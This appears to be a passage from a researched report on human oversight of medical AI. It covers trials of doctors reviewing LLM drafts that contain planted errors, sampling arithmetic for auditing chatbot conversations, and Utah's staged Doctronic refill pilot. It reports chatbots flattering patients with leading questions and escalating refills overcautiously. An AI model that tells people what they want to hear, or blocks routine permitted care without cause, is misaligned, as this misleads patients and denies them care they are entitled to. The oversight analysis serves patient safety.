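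Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In this study, 72 trained doctors worked on six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendation.

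This is encouraging because the warning is easy to produce and shows a busy reviewer where to look. But it works best on errors that other models can recognise, which probably include planted errors. If all the models tend to overlook the same thing, such as how quickly a headache came on, the light may well be green despite the omission.

Both trials also made errors far more common than they would be with a good chatbot. A doctor soon starts checking recommendations if half of them are wrong, but has less reason to read a draft carefully after approving 50 good ones in a row.

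### Four faulty drafts

An experiment with drafted replies came somewhat closer to routine work. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted answers to invented patient messages and edit them as needed. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled medicine
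- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% of the 20 sent the faulty draft unchanged. So s is about one third, much the same as in the dermatology study.

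The ketoacidosis draft is the most worrying because its error could be lethal and, by Medical Economics' account, only five doctors flagged it. If doctors caught lethal errors and missed only typing errors, review would still be worthwhile even when the arithmetic is unfavourable. The draft gave sensible advice about stomach viruses, so the doctor had to notice that it answered the wrong question. The headache reply in the Oxford trial had the same flaw.

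Review may still have improved this set of messages overall, because errors were common: four of the 18 drafts, or 22%, had one. At that rate, a doctor who fixes only a third of the errors does more good than harm unless they also spoil nearly 10% of the good drafts, which seems unlikely when so many drafts were sent unchanged. The doctors' own view of the drafts was much more favorable, with 90% trusting them and 75% thinking them safe to use.

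The simulation involved no real patients, though, and doctors may read more carefully when a real family is waiting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Doctors therefore seem less likely to rubber-stamp whole drafts than in the simulation, but they can still edit a draft's tone and length without correcting a wrong diagnosis.

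### Errors that doctors and models share

A reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) incidentally measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In some, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others, it ran in the background and the doctor didn't see its output.

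Doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions had the right disease among their top three diagnoses in about 75% of cases, compared with 62% for doctors who couldn't, although the second group had no references of any kind. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those who couldn't.

The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, or it could be chance. The 39% is at least as important for oversight, because some cases mislead doctors and models alike, perhaps when a rare disease looks just like a common one. Training doctors to be vigilant won't make them reject a diagnosis they reached independently, but a test result or a second reviewer with different knowledge might.

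Studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, show how much the AI's accuracy matters, although the comparison with chatbots is looser because the tools they used read images and don't write advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones after right advice. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32.

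If an AI is wrong only 2.3% of the time, a reviewer has very little room to improve its advice. Even if the reviewer fixes 40% of the errors, changing one in 100 correct answers to a wrong one is enough to cancel the benefit.

All the experiments with planted errors are simulations, and evidence from real care is thin. One source is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't, and the notes didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors didn't copy the report wholesale, though a doctor may occasionally have adopted a wrong idea and written it up in their own words. The notes also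 showed no sign that the report improved doctors' decisions.

### Two opinions before anyone compares them

If a draft biases the doctor who reads it, one remedy is for the doctor to form an opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of a custom version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate with doctors on diagnostic vignettes. In one workflow the model gave its opinion before the doctor did, and in the other it gave its opinion afterwards. Both groups of doctors did better than those with conventional resources, a better result than Goh and colleagues got by simply giving doctors a chatbot. But *AI Consilium* notes that the collaboration wasn't clearly better than the model alone.

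The dermatology study gives an idea of how much such an arrangement could gain. Before the doctors saw CORA's answers, the 736 cases divided like this:

| First answers | Cases |
|---|---|
| Doctor and CORA both right | 473 |
| Only CORA right | 171 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 |
| Both wrong | 44 |

Always choosing CORA's answer would have got 644 cases right, or 87.5%. Someone who could always tell whether CORA or the doctor was right would have got 692, or 94%. The doctors, judging their own disagreements with CORA, got 608. Overruling CORA would have helped in the 48 cases that only the doctor got right, but a doctor who is party to the disagreement is badly placed to recognise those cases. A specialist who hasn't taken sides might do better, as might a further test or another conversation with the patient.

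Independent opinions are therefore useful even when they don't raise the average score by themselves, because a disagreement shows that a case deserves more attention. Of the 44 cases that both got wrong, any in which they gave the same wrong answer would still go unnoticed. The arrangement also saves the doctor no time, since the doctor has to work up every case before looking at the chatbot's answer.

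### The model checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, swapped the roles of clinician and AI. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. The clinical officer takes the history, decides on the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and a language model then looks for mistakes.

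The first version of this tool, called AI Consult, gave feedback only when the clinician asked for it, so clinicians had to know when they needed help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda rebuilt it to run in the background and check the record at key points in the visit, such as after the clinician has entered the history and examination. A green signal means the model has found no problem, yellow means a minor one, and red means a critical one. The clinician can ignore any of these signals.

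In a study of about 40,000 real visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But doctors identified these errors from the visit notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

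Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore didn't show that patients did better with the tool. It was only large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, which would be a lot to expect in clinics where 98% of patients were already fine two weeks later.

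Documented care did improve. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visit records. The odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult, as were the odds that it contained an appropriate treatment plan. The researchers found no sign that the tool harmed anyone, though they couldn't rule out rare harms. The tool cost four US cents per patient, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

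The panel also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had given a red alert. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow the advice was clinically justified in only 28% of cases.

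So clinicians discard good advice from a model that checks them, much as the doctors in the NOHARM trial did. But the consequences are milder when the model is the one checking. A patient whose clinical officer ignores a correct alert gets the same care as without the tool, whereas a patient whose reviewer overrides a chatbot's correct draft gets worse advice than the chatbot would have given. The main new danger is that a clinician will follow one of the 4% of alerts that contain bad advice.

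The results may not carry over to doctors, who have more training and so perhaps make fewer errors for a model to catch. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. The model was already old in 2025. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend their trial after being told that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

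## How can doctors monitor advice they do not check one by one?

Doctors can't approve every answer from a busy chatbot. If a health service's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, reading them all at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or more than 600 doctors working eight-hour days. Reading 1% would take 50 hours and require six or seven doctors. For ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users, a 1% sample would require 2,500 doctors.

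Most patients would therefore get answers that no doctor has read, and doctors would have to judge the system from samples and other evidence.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose doctors read 250 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious error. That sounds reassuring, but 250 is a small number. If the chatbot makes a serious error in a share p of its conversations, the chance that n random ones contain none is

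(1 − p)^n

If the serious error rate is 1%, the chance that 250 randomly sampled cases contain no serious errors is 0.99^250, or about 8%. By convention, a clean sample rules out an error rate if that rate would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p gives about 3/n, where n is the sample size. The 250 clean cases therefore rule out only rates above 1.2%, and a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors a day in this service.

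| Conversations read, with no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if readers catch only a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The formula assumes that readers notice every error, so the last column allows for missed ones. The doctors who reviewed faulty draft replies in the Baltimore–Washington experiment caught about a third. If auditors do no better, they need 9,000 clean cases instead of 3,000 to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

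If doctors find one serious error in n cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Doctors who find one such error in 3,000 cases would have to read about 1,700 more without finding another before they could again rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

### Finding the failures

Random samples are good for estimating how often a chatbot fails but bad for finding the failures. Say the service's chatbot makes 50 serious errors a day. Forty are among the 2,000 conversations that mention a warning symptom, such as a severe headache or chest pain, and the other ten are scattered across the remaining 98,000. The doctors have about 50 hours a day and could spend them in three ways:

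| What the doctors read | Conversations | Serious errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 1,000 | 0.5 on average |
| 500 with warning symptoms and 500 others | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everything a second model flags | 1,040 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the second model reads every conversation, flags 80% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. These numbers are invented, but the advantage of having doctors review the flagged conversations is large under most reasonable assumptions.

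If the second model wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, doctors would need about 250 hours a day to read the flags. Only one flag in 26 would be a real error, so a doctor's attention might drift. The second model may also miss the same things as the first.

Doctors should also keep reading some conversations at random, because that can uncover a kind of failure nobody thought to look for. They should not treat the error rate in a targeted sample as the chatbot's overall error rate. Ten errors in 1,000 targeted conversations is 1%, twenty times the true rate.

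### Escalation rules, outcomes and incident reports

Doctors who review samples of conversations find mistakes only after patients have received the advice. For dangers that develop within hours, a clinic needs escalation rules that apply during the conversation, such as referring any patient with a severe headache and a stiff neck to the duty doctor. Doctors can monitor these rules by counting the patients who were referred needlessly and those who should have been referred but weren't. The second count is more important but harder to get, because someone has to search the conversations that never reached a doctor.

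Some errors don't show up in a transcript. If the doctor auditing the headache conversation would also have guessed migraine, the audit will miss the error. A hospital could list everyone the chatbot told to stay home and check who came to an emergency department within a week. That would catch mistakes that doctors and chatbots share. But patients may go to a different hospital, and serious outcomes are so rare that comparing their rates takes a huge number of patients, as the researchers in Nairobi learned when they considered extending their trial. Outcome data are more useful for finding individual cases to investigate than for comparing rates.

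Incident reports are cheap to collect but very incomplete. A patient who got bad advice and recovered may never know it was bad, and one who died at home can't report it. A low number of reports could mean that the system is safe or that harm is going unreported.

This evidence also goes out of date when the company changes the model. Three thousand clean conversations with the old version are weak evidence about the new one, and newer models aren't always better, as GPT-5.5's diagnostic results showed. A clinic can keep a fixed set of test cases, including every past failure, and run them before each update. It can also read more conversations than usual in the weeks after the update.

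Finally, a named person needs the power to suspend the system, or to stop it from advising on headaches, without first convincing whoever bought it. Choosing the trigger for a suspension in advance helps. Suppose the service's doctors read 1,000 random conversations a day and pause the chatbot if they find three or more serious errors. At the usual rate of 50 serious errors per 100,000 conversations, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 70 days. If an update made errors ten times as common, the doctors would have an 88% chance of pausing the chatbot on the first day, assuming they recognised every error.

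### Doctronic's refills in Utah

The US state of Utah has tried a staged version of this and published much of the paperwork. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the state's licensing division to temporarily waive a rule so that a company can test a product. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a New York startup whose system renews prescriptions. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

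Doctronic may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on an approved list. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the list has 190 drugs and each renewal costs $4. The system can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, it asks the patient whether the drug is working and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a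 doctor.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. A language model also reviews every conversation in all three phases.

This is a sensible sequence, but the numbers are small. If doctors found no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%. The third phase sets its sample as a percentage, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases doctors read. If Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would be 100. If a faulty update caused a serious error in one renewal out of 200, the sample would contain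 no such errors in about six months out of ten.

The state has since fixed one weakness in the original terms, under which 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have moved blood thinners into the second phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move. But the drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much riskier blood thinner. If the groups follow these classes, aspirin renewals could still qualify apixaban for the second phase.

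The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to go back to the first phase when it changes its model. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original version received.

### What agreement with doctors can show

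Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care video visits, so the figure does not directly measure how well Doctronic handles refills. In the same cases, Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's only 81% of the time. The plans matched more often than the diagnoses either because the illnesses were mild enough for one plan to suit several diagnoses or because the researchers defined a matching plan loosely.

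Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct, since both could mistake a brain bleed for a migraine. When they disagree, the doctor can be the one who is wrong. In the company's study, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's answer in 36.1% of the cases where the diagnoses differed.

The pilot's own data are more relevant. The state released five months of results, and TechTarget gives them as percentages. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious. For 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

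| | Doctor content to renew | Doctor wanted something more |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Doctronic escalated | 87 | 193 |

The table assumes that when a doctor called an escalation overcautious, a renewal would have been fine.

The right-hand column is more important for safety than the headline figure of 91%. Doctors wanted something more in 258 cases, and Doctronic recommended renewal in 65 of them, or one in four. In the third phase, doctors would see only three to seven of those 65, and the rest would go to the pharmacy unread.

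A doctor who disagrees with the AI hasn't always found a dangerous prescription, and may only want a recent blood test. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements it had seen were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but Doctronic supplied those analyses. The office also said that outside testers had found ways an ill-intentioned user might exploit the system, and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

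A high agreement rate can also be easy to get when doctors approve most requests. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the doctors about 74% of the time. Doctronic agreed with them 85% of the time across renewals and escalations together, which is a smaller improvement than the 91% figure suggests. If doctors had renewed 95% of requests, the program that approved everything would have scored 95%.

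The best available benchmark is how often doctors agree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary variation between doctors, and a reviewer who agreed with the system 99% of the time would deserve suspicion, because a careful doctor ought to disagree more often.

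### The medical board asks for a halt

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only once the system was live, and strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that every refill is a clinical decision. Someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it has started to cause harm. A patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

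The state refused the next day. Officials noted in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that 11 of the 14 board members had signed and that the board's role was advisory. They added that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, and that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch. They invited the board to look at the data with them.

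This was a good answer about April 2026 but a weaker one about the later phases. Doctors were still reviewing every prescription by the time of the five-month results, so the best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing had produced evidence mostly about approval before release.

Doctronic's founders replied that keeping the current system was more dangerous. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes them as saying that 125,000 people a year die because they don't take their medication as prescribed. Delays do matter, and the board didn't weigh them in its letter. But people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would do little about those. One founder also told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but a few hundred renewals with a doctor's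 approval can't establish that.

The more specific dispute is about what information the system has. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, the clinician considers whether the drug is the cause. Doctronic can ask about a headache, but the Surescripts record won't show that last month's blood test found failing kidneys, or that a specialist has decided to stop the drug.

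In its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded most of this, including that past results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It also replied, fairly, that ordinary renewals often aren't much better informed. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. Requiring full records would also exclude many of the people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline both.

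It also proposed escalation rules for particular drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery. A yes to any question would send the patient to a doctor. For someone who takes apixaban and has a bad headache, these questions would do more good than an audit at the end of the month. The first refill would last 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review every six months after that.

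The office argued that full records mattered less because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list evidently still contained drugs for which doctors want tests, since in the same memo the office asked for current lab results before the blood thinners are renewed and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

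### From refills to new prescriptions

Utah expanded the programme anyway. It had already added Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. On 5 October 2026 it announced three more pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and can issue a first prescription. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also signed on.

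Some of the newer agreements set explicit pass marks, whereas Doctronic's original one listed what to measure but set no minimum agreement rate. The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the Nolla patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| | Doctors approve first | Doctors review all afterwards | Doctors review a sample |
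|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients, at least 95% agreement | Next 400, same pass mark | At least 10% a month |

Nolla must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks patients such as those who are pregnant or under 18. This is a better test than agreement because it counts the failures most likely to cause harm. But its reliability depends on how many patients should have been stopped. If that is 20 of the first 100, Nolla could catch all 20 and still miss up to 14% of such patients in the long run.

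Acne is a reasonable place to start. Nolla can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a doctor who spots a poor choice a week later can usually correct it. The same weekly review would come too late to help a patient with a brain bleed. Blood thinners fall between the two, so it makes sense that the state proposed visits and blood tests for those drugs in addition to the sampling.

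The state has also tightened its rules for responding to failures. In the pilots that treat new conditions, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and doctors then resume full review of the system's decisions. Outside auditors also examine those decisions.

On 1 December 2026 the website of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the programme as still running. Doctronic's 12-month term had ended in October. Doctronic could ask for an extension, but in late October the office said in its published answers that it still had to decide on any continuation.

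### Who should do the monitoring?

A patient's own doctor sees too few of a chatbot's cases to notice patterns, but may be the first to learn that the chatbot gave dangerous advice. This makes the doctor a valuable source of incident reports.

A hospital can link the conversations to what later happened to the patients, and it can withdraw the chatbot. A large hospital could also spare the 150 hours needed to read 3,000 conversations. A practice with three doctors could not, and it might not have that many conversations.

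The company that runs a chatbot has every conversation, can run a second model over all of them, and is usually the only one able to fix a fault. It also has an interest in results that look good. Doctronic, for example, is paid for each renewal, and it supplied both the 99.2% figure and the analyses of its own disagreements with doctors.

A state can demand data from the company and end the pilot, as Utah can at any time and for any reason. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, so there is little federal oversight in this case. But Utah's AI office has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and according to its own slides it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. Its director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare in *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills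 through regulatory relief program* that the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time", referring to the limits on who may do what. This may not reassure doctors who see those limits as a matter of patient safety.

The American Medical Association called for audits of medical AI in June 2026. In October it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Under the framework, a system gains authority through evidence and can lose it. Utah's phases follow a similar principle. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, is nonetheless sceptical about the pilots. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own would have to meet very high standards, and that he didn't think they could.

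Earned authority is a good principle, but it needs specific limits. Evidence from antidepressant refills shouldn't qualify a system to renew blood thinners, and evidence from one model shouldn't automatically apply to its replacement. Unless somebody has written down what would end a system's authority, the system tends to keep it, because patients come to rely on the service and the clinic reassigns the staff who used to do the work.

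The company should probably do most of the counting, since it has the data, but someone it doesn't pay should choose the random sample and judge the cases. The hospital or clinic should track outcomes where it can, and the power to suspend should belong to someone whose income doesn't depend on the number of renewals. Utah has partly done this by having third parties validate Doctronic's data. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews for Nolla, which met the board before the state approved its pilot.

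## What can doctors do about chatbots patients use on their own?

Utah can demand Doctronic's data and end its pilot, but family doctors have no such powers over ChatGPT. When the headache patient asks it a question, no doctor will approve the reply. Doctors can still influence how companies build their chatbots, and they can talk to their patients about using them.

### Doctors who advise the companies

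OpenAI's physicians write test conversations and grade sample answers before patients use the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), they shaped how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician and how it explains things clearly without oversimplifying. OpenAI says physicians also tested the health feature with connected medical data before its July release.

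Fierce Healthcare reported that Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead this network, told reporters the tests have to include situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". For example, a doctor in the network could turn the headache message into a test case in which the patient types "terrible headache" without saying how it began, and give most of the points to replies that ask. If OpenAI then improved the model until it passed, the change would probably reach more headache patients in a week than the doctor could see in a career.

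This sort of work may already be helping. OpenAI reports that in the comparison where physicians preferred answers from a free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, to those of other physicians, the model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for missing context. But the models were getting stronger in general, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the physicians' work.

The physicians who graded answers for ChatGPT Health don't find out what happens to the patients who use it. The Russian article *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026) notes that expert grading isn't clinical validation and that OpenAI hasn't published data on how these patients fare. Physicians had given feedback on the models' answers more than 600,000 times by the January launch, but the Mount Sinai test still exposed faults.

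Doctors outside the companies can therefore help without an invitation by testing the chatbots and publishing the results. After the Mount Sinai study, OpenAI said it welcomed independent evaluation but objected that the test might not reflect real use, according to dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature*.

Companies, not their advisers, also decide how cautious a chatbot should be. OpenAI says its models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when it is needed, and avoid recommending it 99% of the time when it isn't. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users has an emergency. At those rates, the chatbot would miss up to 400 emergencies a day and send about 400,000 people to hospital unnecessarily. The real number of false alarms is probably much lower, because most everyday questions are clearly not about emergencies.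 Even so, making the chatbot more cautious would reduce missed emergencies but increase false alarms.

Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for Copilot Health, with an internal clinical team and an outside panel of over 250 physicians who contribute guidance and safety feedback. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* goes a little further and says that clinicians and external reviewers inform the product's governance as well as its development. But "inform" doesn't necessarily mean they can delay a release, and a panel that can only advise against one has no control in the sense used here.

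Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies partly on rules for its customers. Its usage policy requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it goes out, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic launches health features for Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced an earlier version of these requirements for organisations that build on its models. A clinic that puts Claude on its website would need a professional to check the headache advice, but the same patient could apparently ask Claude directly and get an answer that nobody checks. For those users, Anthropic says it designed Claude to include disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals.

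### Getting patients to mention it

Many patients are reluctant to tell their doctor that they have asked a chatbot. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites data from the appointment-booking company Zocdoc in which 39% of patients feared their doctor would judge them for using AI. They may be worrying too much, because 77% of doctors felt positive about patients using it.

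Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, starts by asking patients what they want to discuss, then asks what they have looked at online, heard from influencers and heard from AI. Patients can admit to using a chatbot more easily when it is listed with other ordinary sources. Thomas Kim, a psychiatrist in Austin, is more worried and recommends asking about chatbots the way doctors ask about safety issues such as access to firearms (Pierce (2026), in *Bot Talk*). Kim is thinking of patients who may feel that only the chatbot understands them, and the comparison makes sense for them, but Spotts's approach is probably better for someone with a sore knee.

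Doctors can also ask whether the patient acted on the answer. Someone who stopped taking a blood pressure drug last week needs a different conversation from someone who only read about its side effects.

### Reading the conversation together

A patient who reports only that "ChatGPT thinks it's a migraine" gives a doctor very little information. Jordan Dale, a hospital doctor and chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist, prefers patients to walk through the whole exchange. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Dale describes patients who arrived after a chatbot had given them a different diagnosis. Some had forgotten to give it their full list of medicines. Others hadn't told it whether a particular movement made the pain go away, because nobody had asked them.

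It is best for a doctor to read the patient's own messages before the chatbot's replies, because a fluent wrong answer can sway a doctor too. The messages describe the symptoms in the patient's words, perhaps written while the pain was at its worst, and the doctor can form an opinion from them first.

The doctor should also look for leading questions. Adam Rodman, the Beth Israel physician who helped lead the o1 study, warns in Harvard Health's *AI in health care* that chatbots often tell people what they seem to want to hear. A patient who typed "this is just stress, isn't it?" may have got agreement instead of the list of possible causes that a neutral question would have produced.

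If the patient still trusts the original answer, they can add the missing fact on their own phone and ask again. If adding that a headache "came on within a minute" changes the advice from rest to emergency care, the patient can see why the doctor asked. Having the patient type also avoids a privacy problem. Dale points out that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, doesn't cover consumer apps such as ChatGPT Health, so clinicians are usually reluctant to put a patient's records into one.

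All of this takes time, and an OpenAI executive put the average US appointment at under 15 minutes. A patient with a forty-page chat could bring just the first message, the final answer and any parts that worried them.

### When the chatbot noticed something the doctor missed

In the West Health and Gallup survey, 22% of people who had recently used AI for health believed it had helped them identify a concern sooner (Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*). The survey data can't show whether they were right. In the documented case of the lupus patient in Boston, a model detected something the medical team had overlooked, but the patient hadn't brought in a chatbot conversation. The following consultation is invented.

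A patient with type 2 diabetes has had numb feet for a year. Their doctor has attributed the numbness to nerve damage from the diabetes, a common complication. The patient describes their symptoms to a chatbot and lists all their medicines, including metformin, a diabetes drug they have taken for nine years. The chatbot suggests a vitamin B12 test, because long-term metformin use can lower B12 and B12 deficiency also damages nerves.

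The doctor may well want to defend the original diagnosis, as some of the dermatology physicians did when CORA correctly contradicted them. But before deciding whether that diagnosis is right, the doctor can confirm how long the patient has taken metformin, see that nobody has measured the patient's B12 for years, and order a cheap blood test.

If the B12 result is low, the doctor starts treatment, tells the patient that the chatbot's suggestion was a good one, and explains that diabetes may have caused some of the damage, so feeling may not fully return. If the result is normal, the doctor can show it to the patient, which is more convincing than an appeal to experience. Either way, it would be sensible to check whether the practice has other patients on long-term metformin who have numb feet and haven't had a B12 test.

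### When the chatbot was wrong

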